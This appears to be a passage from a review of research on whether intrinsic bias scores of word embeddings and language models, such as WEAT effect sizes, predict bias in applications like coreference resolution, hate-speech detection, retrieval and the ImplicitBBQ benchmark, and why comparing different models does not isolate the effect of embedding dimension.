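Even if a larger embedding's lower bias score reflected a real reduction in bias, the applications built on it might be no fairer. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested how closely embedding bias scores track application bias across hundreds of trained models. It used the WEAT effect size, so smaller cosines in some embeddings cannot alone explain a weak correlation.

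The researchers made skip-gram and fastText embeddings more or less biased in two ways. The first was to remove a small share of the training sentences. They removed sentences that expressed a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to weaken it, or sentences that contradicted it to strengthen it. The second was to move the vectors of stereotypically related words apart or closer together after training. The researchers then trained application models on each embedding, keeping the vectors fixed.

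One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a word like *she* refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may choose the nurse because it associates farmers with men. The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured application bias as the differences between groups in precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.

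No relationship between embedding effect size and system bias held across all the conditions. In coreference resolution, higher effect sizes correlated moderately with more biased systems for skip-gram embeddings but not for fastText embeddings. In English hate-speech detection, the correlation for recall was moderately positive when the vectors were modified after training and moderately negative when the training text was changed, so the combined results showed no apparent relationship.

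The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the direction of the bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, English hate-speech systems had 10 points higher precision for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women, but with skip-gram vectors they had 4 points lower precision. For a similar reason, a lower WEAT score at a larger dimension would be a poor basis for predicting bias in an application. However, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test different dimensions, so the two could still be linked when only the dimension changes.

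Later studies suggest that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalyses the 2020 experiments, taking the words for the embedding score from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference resolution but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference systems' F1 scores still differed by about 0.1 between groups, where F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

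The choice of data matters in the same way. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) compared an internal measure of gender bias with errors in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. One measure accounted for 57% of the variation in the other when both used the biographies, but 2.5% when the internal measure used a different dataset. A study of embedding dimension could likewise find or miss an effect on applications depending on the words it tests.

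Studies of newer models still disagree. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies matching measures before and after a language model receives instructions for a task, and reports that its existing biases can carry over. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the early negative results mostly concern static word embeddings and tasks unlike today's automated decisions. Its review finds weak links in some studies that trained a model further for a task, and stronger links in some that only gave it instructions. By contrast, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a bias score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

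For search, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) is more relevant. It examines whether associations in image and caption embeddings carry over into retrieval results, and as its title indicates, they do. A closer link between embedding bias and biased results is plausible here because retrieval depends directly on similarity between vectors, without a separately trained classifier. But without a comparison of embedding sizes, this finding cannot show whether adding dimensions would weaken that link.

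### Why comparing different models does not isolate dimension

Larger language models usually represent words with longer vectors, so it may seem simpler to compare their behaviour with that of smaller models. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about people whose group membership was only implied, for instance by a statement that someone prays five times a day. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean stereotypical answers. When the text gave too little information to answer, Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.39, while two much smaller models, Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini, scored 0.23 and 0.28.

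This does not show that longer vectors increase bias, because the models differ in much besides dimension, as did the versions of BERT that Rai and Awekar compared. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.33, below the smaller Llama model and almost the same as GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 0.34. Adding an instruction to be fair reduced the average score of the eight open-weight models by 59% without changing the length of their vectors.
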